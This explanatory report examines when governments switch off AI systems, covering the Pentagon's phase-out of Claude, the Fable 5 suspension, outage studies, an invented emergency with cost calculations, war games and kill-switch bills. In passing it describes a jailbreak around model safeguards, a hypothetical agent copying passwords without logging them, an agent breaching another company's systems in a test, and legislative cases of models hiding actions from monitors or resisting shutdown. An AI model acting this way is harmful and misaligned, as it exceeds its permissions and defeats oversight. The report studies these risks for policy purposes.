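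In the Reuters report, an official said that staff now did some searches of large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers were also giving up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the AI agents they had built to sift data, according to the report. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, which contained prompts and workflows made with Claude Code. One contractor complained that Grok, the alternative from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

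Kahn worried about errors as well as delay. People who have used a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong. After a switch, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. The bet was reasonable because the administration was divided. As late as 3 September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). In Nosal and Ordoñez's model, banks that expect a rescue set aside less cash. Users who expect a reprieve likewise have less reason to prepare a replacement, so they may waste some of the time a long phase-out gives them.

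### What had happened by the deadline

In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). The Pentagon as a whole missed its deadline by about a month. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks with Anthropic, said about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), he also said Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September.

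Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the BBC learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. According to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), former soldiers and contractors told the BBC that Claude had still been in active use the week before, including in operations against Iran. Michael's account and theirs can both be true, because Maven was not the only system that used Claude.

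The whole change took a little over seven months from the first order, so Saunders's estimate was too long for most systems, although the department may have sped up its usual approvals. The effect on the military's work is harder to establish. Michael said the transition had "been great", that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, and that Grok was faster than both. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

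Neither man was neutral, because Michael was defending his own department's policy and Sankar credited Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models. The staff who complained weren't neutral either, since they preferred Claude and wanted to keep it. But they complained early in the phase-out and the reassurances came at the end, so both sides could be right if the losses were real at first and faded as people adapted.

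One official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's own platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect it to their email. The gap therefore mostly reflects different ways of working, rather than what the military had lost.

Michael did concede to the critics of dependence that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. By October the department was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as publicly released models that anyone can run.

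Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under different laws and got different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the administrative record behind the measures was "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Her ruling of 27 August struck down the wider campaign against the company but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

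The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 on 25 September that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority held that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court had earlier refused to suspend the designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in military supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

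Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. A victory would not restore Claude's previous role at the Pentagon, because staff have rebuilt their workflows around other models. Switching back would require more approvals and more relearning, so it would take much longer than a court would need to reverse the ban.

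### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying capabilities as Claude Mythos 5, a model for selected organisations, but more safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

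In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes how Anthropic responded to an order about foreigners. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, including American customers. Rozenshtein adds that such a control could be counterproductive, because some of the researchers needed to fix the problem might be foreign nationals who could no longer use the model.

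The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account. He said a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

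Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. According to the company, the government's letter did not specify the danger, and officials had given only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, hardly any developer could release a new model.

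If Anthropic was right about the other models, the suspension removed little danger, because an attacker could have used one of them instead. But a demonstration that finds minor flaws doesn't show the worst a skilled attacker could do with the same technique. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to play down the danger. Officials had to decide before they knew how serious the danger was, much as Colonial's supervisor stopped the pipeline before anyone knew how far the malware had spread.

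The government eased the order in stages. In late June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. Anthropic had added safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

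Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers could go back to the ones they had used before 9 June. Many of the reported complaints were about the restored model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users finding that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. Anthropic said that some routine coding would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that it would try to get better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests. For these customers, the restrictions were a smaller loss than a full withdrawal, but they lasted longer than the 19 days.

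### Did dependence buy time?

The military had used Claude for more than a year and got six months to replace it. Customers had used Fable for three days and lost access the same evening. This is consistent with officials allowing more time when more people depend on a system, but other differences between the cases could also explain the gap.

| | Claude in the US military | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
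|---|---|---|
| Use before the order | More than a year on classified networks | Three days |
| Time allowed | Six months | Hours |
| The government's stated fear | Anthropic might alter or restrict the model | Attackers might use the model |
| Legal power | Mainly laws on government purchasing and supply chains | Probably export-control law |
| Substitutes at the start | Few or none with approval for classified work | Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models |
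| Who would bear the disruption | Mainly the government and its contractors | Mainly private customers |
| Result | Use ended after about seven months | Fable returned after 19 days with new limits |

The stated dangers differed in urgency. Any user who knew the Fable jailbreak could have tried it that night, whereas the Pentagon feared something that Anthropic might do later. An official who ignored how much users depended on the systems might therefore still have acted faster against Fable.

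The law also affected how the systems were withdrawn. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably used a kind of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. In the military case the government was the customer, so it could choose when to stop using the product.

The government would also have borne much of the disruption from cutting off Claude in the middle of a war, but little of the disruption from suspending Fable. Officials may be more patient when the losses fall on their own staff. That would look the same as being patient because users depend on the system, but it would not protect a hospital or a bank.

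The six months are hard to reconcile with how the Pentagon described the danger. Suppose a sudden withdrawal would do 100 units of harm and a gradual one 20, so that waiting avoids 80 units of harm. If sabotage by the supplier would do 2,000, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of sabotage during those six months is below 4 percent. If officials weighed the two at all, those who allowed the full period must have thought the danger small or the dependence very great. Judge Lin's ruling suggests another explanation, that they wanted to punish Anthropic for refusing their terms and criticising them.

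It is also doubtful that anyone calculated the six-month period from the military's needs. The president announced it on the first day, and the department ordered contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic as part of the phase-out. A better test of whether dependence gives users more time before a system is withdrawn would be a dangerous flaw in a system that private organisations had used for years, under the same law and with the same kind of danger as in the Fable case.

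### Italy's ban and shorter outages

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. Programmers elsewhere in Europe kept their access, so researchers could compare them with programmers in Italy.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to estimate the effect of Italy's ban on ChatGPT. They measured how output in Italy changed after the ban and subtracted the change in other countries over the same days. The difference is the effect of the ban, provided that output would otherwise have changed equally in both groups. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in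 the first two working days and then recovered. Data on web searches and on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, indicated that many Italians had found ways around the ban.

Later evidence makes the 50 percent drop less certain. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) measured both the quantity and the quality of code from more than 36,000 GitHub users. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so even a reliable figure from 2023 would be weak evidence of what would happen to an organisation that had spent years building its work around an AI system.

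Outages offer another way to measure dependence, because they begin without warning and their timing is unrelated to users' plans. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2025), Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading volume fell while ChatGPT was down, and fell more for companies that had released news just before or during the outage. Investors had apparently been using ChatGPT to interpret the news. But a fall in activity is a poor measure of harm, because an investor who delays a trade by a few hours may lose very little.

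An outage can also disable the system a customer would switch to. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. A customer who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both at the same time.

### Why short interruptions are a poor guide

People can postpone most work for a few hours, and they have little reason to reorganise if they expect the system back by evening. In a long switch-off, the postponed work piles up. Someone who had only seen outages could therefore be misled about the effects of a long switch-off.

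Suppose an insurance office receives 100 claims a day and can process 110 with its AI system but only 60 without it. A one-day outage leaves a backlog of 40 claims, which takes four days to clear. The monthly total is unchanged, and no claim waits more than a few hours longer than usual. If the system is unavailable for 20 working days, the backlog reaches 800 claims and takes another 80 working days to clear. A claim that arrives just as the system is restored waits more than seven working days. For some customers, such as a patient who cannot start treatment until the insurer approves it, one wait that long is much worse than several short ones.

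Workarounds have the opposite effect. Suppose that after five days the staff learn to use another model and can process 90 claims a day. The backlog after 20 days is then 350. Multiplying the first week's losses by four would have given an estimate of 800, and relying on the one-day outage would have suggested no lasting loss. The Italian programmers' recovery after two days fits this pattern, as does the change from complaints to reassurances at the Pentagon.

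In a wider switch-off, other providers may not have enough capacity for everyone who needs to switch at once. Italians could get round the block by hiding their location because ChatGPT was still running elsewhere. This does not work if a developer or a government withdraws a model worldwide, as happened with Fable.

Long use can also weaken the skills that people would fall back on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to spot growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or in the doctors'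 workload may explain some of the fall.

A randomised experiment in Turkey supports the same conclusion for people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), gave some school pupils an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. Those pupils did 48 percent better than pupils without one during practice, but 17 percent worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. An office whose staff never learned to do the work without AI could therefore lose more output when the system is switched off than the system had added.

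## How uncertainty would tilt an order to switch off an AI system

The two withdrawals of 2026 were easier to decide than a case in which private organisations had relied on a model for years and it might do serious harm the same night. The following emergency and all its numbers are invented.

### An invented emergency

Suppose a large model has been on sale for three years. Hospitals use it to sort referrals, banks to check payments and councils to answer phone calls, mostly through other companies' software. One afternoon, two security firms report that the model, while working as an agent on customers' computers, copied passwords it did not need and did not log it. The provider confirms one case and blames a faulty update. Nobody knows whether the passwords have been sent elsewhere. A minister who has the power to switch the model off must decide that evening whether to do so, without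 a list of the organisations that would lose the service.

Switching the model off causes a loss of 5 units through ordinary disruption. There is also a chance *q* that the disruption spreads from one organisation to another, which would add a loss of 300. Leaving the model on causes no loss if it is safe, but there is a chance *r* that it does harm, with a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is therefore 5 + 300*q* for switching it off and 1,000*r* for leaving it on.

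The minister's advisers estimate *q* at about 5 percent and *r* at about 3 percent. They are not confident in either figure, and think *q* could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent and *r* from 0.5 to 10 percent.

| How the minister treats the unknowns | Cost of switching off | Cost of leaving on | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess for both | 20 | 30 | Switch off |
| Worst case for the cascade, best guess for the model | 65 | 30 | Leave on |
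| Best guess for the cascade, worst case for the model | 20 | 100 | Switch off |
| Worst case for both | 65 | 100 | Switch off |

The evidence is the same in every row. Only the second row, where the minister applies one-sided pessimism to the switch-off, favours leaving the model on.

A minister who reasoned like the rescuers of banks could easily end up in that row, judging it prudent to keep the service running because nobody can put a limit on the damage from a sudden withdrawal. That reasoning works for a bank only if the cost of a rescue has a limit. In the invented emergency, leaving the model on could do more harm than switching it off, so the same reasoning supports switching it off at least as strongly.

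The last row follows from the view that precaution counts against both options. The rules for choosing without probabilities also favour a switch-off. Maximin favours it because its worst outcome is a loss of 305, compared with 1,000 for leaving the model on, and minimax regret favours it because its largest possible regret is 305, compared with 995. But maximin is as poor a guide here as it is for a bank, because it ignores how unlikely the harm may be.

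Other numbers can reverse any of these results. If the best guess for *r* were 1 percent, leaving the model on would cost 10, less than switching it off in the first row. If the worst case for *q* were 8 percent, switching off would cost less in the second row, at 29 against 30. If the worst case for *r* were 6 percent, leaving the model on would cost less in the last row, at 60 against 65. Caution does not always favour the same option, but a minister who is cautious about only one option can reach a different decision without learning anything new.

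The minister may not need to resolve both unknowns. Switching off has the lower expected loss whenever *r* is more than 0.5 percent plus three tenths of *q*. Even if *q* is 20 percent, that threshold is only 6.5 percent, so if the advisers could show that the chance of harm was higher than that, the minister could order the switch-off without knowing what depended on the model.

The calculation also assumes that a switch-off removes all the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that stopping one system may not stop a process that involves several, and that it doesn't undo earlier consequences. In the invented case, a criminal may already have the passwords. If a switch-off removes only a share *e* of the danger, its expected cost at the best guesses is 20 + 30(1 − *e*), so it is worthwhile only if it removes more than two thirds of the danger.

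An order might also be hard to carry out. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that cutting off a system locally is probably trivial, because "you literally unplug a cable", but doing it worldwide would be almost impossible. Cutting the electricity may not work quickly either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

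### Why the minister may fear the switch-off more

The harm from a switch-off begins within minutes of the order and is easy to trace to the minister who signed it. If a hospital cancels operations on Friday morning, people know that the order caused it. Harm from a model left running may come months later, and the public may blame the provider, the criminals who used the passwords or the customer who failed to notice.

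Suppose the minister fears blame for a cascade caused by the order, and so counts it as 300 units worse than it is for the public. The expected harm from switching off then appears to be 5 + 600 × 0.05, or 35, and the minister leaves the model on. If the minister also added 300 units to the harm from a model left running, the expected harm from leaving it on would appear to be 39, and the minister would switch it off. Fear of blame therefore tilts the decision towards leaving the model on only if the minister expects less blame for that choice.

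People tend to blame acts more than omissions. Rescuing a failing firm is an act, so it is hard to explain rescues by fear of blame. With an AI system, the act is switching it off, so both this tendency and the fear of traceable harm favour leaving it on.

A clear duty could weaken this effect, as it does for a lifeguard. If the law names one official who must decide whether to stop a dangerous model, that official has to defend leaving it on. But *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that American lawmakers' proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

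Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip in a data centre could be made to stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Switching the system off would then be an omission rather than an act, but only if a person had to decide whether to keep sending the messages. If a computer sent them automatically, the official could still leave the system running by doing nothing. A fault in the signal could also stop every chip at once and cause the cascade that officials feared.

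The minister also relies on the provider for information. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists questions that officials may have to answer before they order a shutdown, including which intervention would stop the incident with the least disruption. To answer that, the minister needs to know who depends on the model, and the provider has the best records.

By evening the provider could give the minister a long list of hospitals and banks that switching off the model would affect. The list might be accurate, and if it raised the minister's estimate of *q* from 5 to 10 percent, the expected cost of switching off would rise from 20 to 35. But nobody could draw up an equally specific list of the harm the model might do if it stayed on. AIG's warnings in 2009 had a similar advantage in being specific.

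### Dependence that grows while officials wait

Several writers expect dependence on AI systems to make them harder to switch off. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grew out of a visit to the British Foreign Office, where officials had asked that question. The post describes six properties that can make a system hard to unplug, including speed, multiple points of failure and the ability to copy itself. It compares dependence to being "too big to fail". Unplugging a system that other valuable things depend on would damage them too, which makes unplugging it less desirable and gives the people who would lose those things a reason to resist.

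The second point matters more in an emergency because it affects who would agree to the switch-off. A hospital that would lose its referral system tomorrow has a clear reason to object, but the people the model might harm don't know that they would be the ones harmed. The post's author thinks agreement is harder to reach when the danger is ambiguous, and expects emotional attachment to AI systems to create perhaps as much resistance as economic need.

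Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish formal authority from practical control. An organisation may have the legal right to stop a system and access to the machines, but find it increasingly difficult to stop the system because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, because an organisation can keep skilled staff and practise working without the system. Vermeer made a similar point about companies, telling Hall that incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one would be easy, because a shutdown would harm their competitive position and operations.

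Suppose *q* rises by one percentage point for each month the minister waits, as more organisations adopt the model and more staff forget how to work without it. The expected cost of switching it off rises from 20 to 29 after three months and 32 after four, while the cost of leaving it on stays at 30. After four months, the minister would have a case for leaving the model on, even though it had become no safer.

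A minister who foresees this has a reason to act early. Waiting can still be sensible if it brings better evidence about the model or gives customers time to prepare, but the minister would have to warn them. Customers who don't know that a switch-off is possible will probably keep building their work around the model.

These arguments are mostly by analogy, and none of these writers measured how dependence affects a decision to shut a system down. Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula in which the capacity to intervene depends on six factors, including dependence and fallback capacity, but they say that it is not a calibrated index and does not specify how the factors combine. Some evidence, such as the Polish colonoscopy study, suggests that long use of AI can weaken skills, and the Pentagon's staff found it hard to give up Claude. Stopping a system therefore plausibly becomes harder over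 time, but this evidence doesn't establish how quickly that happens or whether the difficulty would dissuade officials from stopping it.

The argument could also fail for some systems. If switching to rival models becomes easier, a product may be easier to withdraw than it was a year earlier, even if it has more users. In the example, *q* would then fall while the minister waited.

### What could push the minister towards a switch-off

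A visible incident would change the minister's incentives. If the model had already shut down a water company, the public would expect a response, so leaving the model on would look like a decision rather than inaction. The minister could expect severe blame for a second incident.

Fear of AI was already widespread in September 2026, after a series of incidents that summer in which AI systems went "rogue". Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in its development. Those answers are about AI in general, so people who want a pause may still object if switching off a particular system takes down their bank's website.

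*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Planners assumed that Democrats in Congress would then move quickly to shut down AI. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

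The planners also expected obstacles. The world economy had come to depend heavily on building AI infrastructure, so slowing AI down could do serious economic damage. Unlike a hospital's dependence on AI, this dependence comes from investment as well as use. Anyone could download many capable models and run them independently, which would reduce the benefit of withdrawing a commercial one. Curi's report is good evidence of what companies were preparing for, but weak evidence of what Congress would do.

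Fear of blame can also lead to a needless switch-off. Suppose *r* is really 1 percent, so the public's expected loss is 10 units if the model stays on and 20 if it is switched off. After a public disaster, the minister still adds 300 units of blame to the loss from a cascade but now adds 3,000 to the loss from a second AI incident. With blame included, the minister's expected loss is 40 for leaving the model on and 35 for switching it off, so the minister orders the switch-off even though it doubles the public's expected loss.

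If one company's model causes a disaster, fear may lead officials to also withdraw models that only resemble it, much as depositors pull their money from banks that resemble a failed one.

### Whether a stop can be undone

Officials may also be more willing to switch a system off if they think they can switch it back on. A provider can restart a model much more easily than a government can revive a failed bank. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, although with new restrictions.

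Restarting the service does not undo all the effects of the shutdown. If an emergency call waited too long because staff were sorting calls by hand, the patient may have died. Staff who have forgotten how to do a job without AI can relearn it, but not overnight. Some customers may have rebuilt their work around another model and may never come back.

Leaving the model on can be just as irreversible. Nobody can reliably retrieve passwords that have reached criminals, or undo a payment that has passed through several countries. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest asking whether people could still take back the work they have handed over, rather than whether they nominally have the right to. By that standard, an organisation that let its last experienced staff go may have made a switch-off hard to reverse years before the emergency.

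The rescuers' argument for buying time also applies to a short stop. Suppose two days of investigation would settle whether the model is dangerous. Stopping it for that long costs 1 unit and has a 1 percent chance of a cascade costing 300, so it costs 4 on average. Service resumes if the model proves safe, but there is a 3 percent chance that it proves dangerous and a full switch-off costs a further 20. The total expected cost is about 4.6, compared with 20 for a full switch-off at once and 30 for leaving the model on indefinitely.

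But the minister could also leave the model running during a two-day investigation. If the harm is equally likely to occur on each of the next 100 days, 2 percent of the risk comes in those two days. The expected cost is then about 1.2, less than that of the short stop. If half the risk comes in those two days, perhaps because criminals already have the passwords and will use them quickly, the expected cost is about 15 and the short stop is better. With these numbers, the short stop is better whenever more than about 14 percent of the risk comes in the first two days.

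How soon the danger could cause harm may therefore matter as much as its size. When the threat is urgent, being able to reverse a shutdown is a good reason to act quickly. The minister may do better to leave the model on briefly while investigators work if the threat is slow and the delay has a firm end.

Two days may also be too short. If the provider controls the evidence, investigators may learn only what it chooses to tell them, and the minister may face the same decision on Saturday with a larger backlog at the hospitals.

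### How officials behaved in exercises

RAND has tested similar decisions in games. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, held over two months from spring 2025, in which participants played senior advisers to the American president. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, robots, and water and power systems across the country. At first nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents were acting on their own and spreading through the world's computers.

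In all four exercises the players wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, but doubted that the government could do so on a large scale. They had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect, and started from the government's general list of critical sectors. Like the minister, they faced contagion uncertainty about a shutdown, because they expected their emergency measures to have significant social and economic effects but could not estimate them.

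The players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. This is some evidence that fear of the AI system can outweigh fear of the shutdown. But 26 people had already died in the scenario, so the danger was much more visible than it would be if a system had only copied a few passwords. The players were also worried about several kinds of infected machine, so their choice was broader than whether to withdraw one useful model.

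The players' preferred response depended heavily on who had launched the attack. If China had, they favoured a military response to deter further aggression, but if an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted China's help to contain it. They therefore looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In every exercise, some players also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against further AI attacks. Switching off a widely used model could remove part of that defence, and the minister's simple calculation leaves out this risk.

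A second set of exercises came closer to the problem of acting against a system that officials want to keep. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks.

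Taking action against the developer, a strategic asset, meant admitting a failure of oversight and accepting political and economic damage. The players had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT independently, so they relied on the developer's own, possibly biased, account of the risks. They had also not agreed in advance what would count as a national crisis, so they spent time debating that instead of responding.

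Halfway through, the organisers introduced a competing model that anyone could download, with the same capabilities and few safeguards. The government could then no longer influence the attacks through FlowGPT's developer. In the minister's calculation, such a competitor would lower *e*, the share of the danger that a switch-off removes.

The two sets of games are consistent with the idea that visible harm pushes officials towards a shutdown and a stake in the system makes them reluctant, but they can't establish it. Smith and colleagues drew their findings from notes of the discussions, and only 17 of the 50 participants they list were current or former officials. The rest were analysts, many from RAND. The designers also decided how dangerous the AI systems were. Nobody in either set of games risked losing a job or seeing a hospital close, so they are a poor test of whether fear of blame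 would change a real decision.

*G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the G7's finance ministers have agreed to simulate AI cyberattacks on banks. The organisers could also test the withdrawal of a model that banks use by telling the players, halfway through, that the banks' defences run on the model under suspicion.

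## Shutdown laws, partial measures and backup systems

The minister in the invented emergency could only leave the model on or switch it off for everyone. A provider can also slow the model down, turn off a feature, suspend some customers or move everyone to an older version. Lawmakers in Washington and London proposed emergency powers over AI systems in 2026, and the European Commission already has some. How much these powers would help the minister depends on when officials may use them and whether hospitals and banks have a backup.

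### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. The bill would cover any AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company sells others access to it and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

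These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident". Such incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, and a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage, and any pursuit by the system of a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Events during structured testing don't count.

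The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", so a credible warning would not be enough. In the invented emergency, officials would have to show either that the model had concealed the copied passwords, rather than failed to log them because of a bug, or that it had pursued a goal nobody intended. Otherwise they could not use this power, even though their best guesses gave switching the model off the lower expected cost.

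The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the OpenAI incident and the June order against Anthropic's models. The emergency power probably would not have applied to either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the OpenAI breach began inside a structured test of an unreleased model. In June, officials feared what attackers might do with Fable 5, but the bill does not treat fear of future misuse as a covered incident.

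Most of the listed incidents also have no minimum level of harm, which makes the trigger even broader. An agent that raised its own spending limit to finish a task might count, even if it cost its owner only a few dollars.

Any action the Secretary orders must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. In terms of the minister's calculation, the Secretary would therefore have to consider *r*, the chance that the model does harm, but would have no explicit duty to consider *q*, the chance that withdrawing it causes a cascade.

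The bill deals with that harm in its instructions for writing the rules, which the Secretary would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and also whether to require companies to prepare graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. The measures are:

- slowing the model down, or limiting users' access or the computing power it gets
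- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

But the Secretary could consider all this and still leave it out of the rules. The bill's examples of what an emergency order may contain don't include switching to a backup system. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary could probably order a switch anyway, but a provider without a backup ready could not comply right away.

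In the August article *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) complains that the June order left officials with "no graduated options". He describes the bill as a way to restrict a model first and shut it down only when no smaller measure would be enough. But the bill's text does not require the Secretary to try a smaller measure before a larger one.

After receiving an order, the company must tell users about it as far as practicable, including how it might affect them. The bill does not require warning beforehand. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to reply, and a failure to reply counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives no right of appeal to a hospital that has lost the service.

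Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. If that fails, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, but by then Democrats will control the House and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post there.

### Britain and the European Union

British MPs proposed a similar power as an addition to a government bill on protecting essential services from cyberattacks. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward, would allow ministers to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that runs in one. A minister could act before a catastrophe occurred, but would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had already helped to compromise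 important computer systems and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

The amendment's definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. Shutting down a data centre could also cause such disruption, since the centre may run payroll, hospital records and other services unrelated to the suspect model. But the minister would only have to consider disruption caused by the AI system. This encourages pessimism about the system without equal pessimism about the effects of a shutdown, which favours shutting it down.

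Data centre operators would have to hold regular exercises to make sure they could receive an order safely and carry it out. These exercises would test whether they could stop the model, but not whether a hospital could manage without it. Before restarting, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another, so a shutdown might last longer than the investigation that justified it. Ministers would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days.

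In September the UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

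For the minister, this means that a national switch-off might remove only a small share of the danger while the country bore all the disruption. That argument is good when the threat comes from attackers abroad, who would keep their access, but much less convincing when a model is malfunctioning inside British hospitals, because switching it off there would stop most of the harm.

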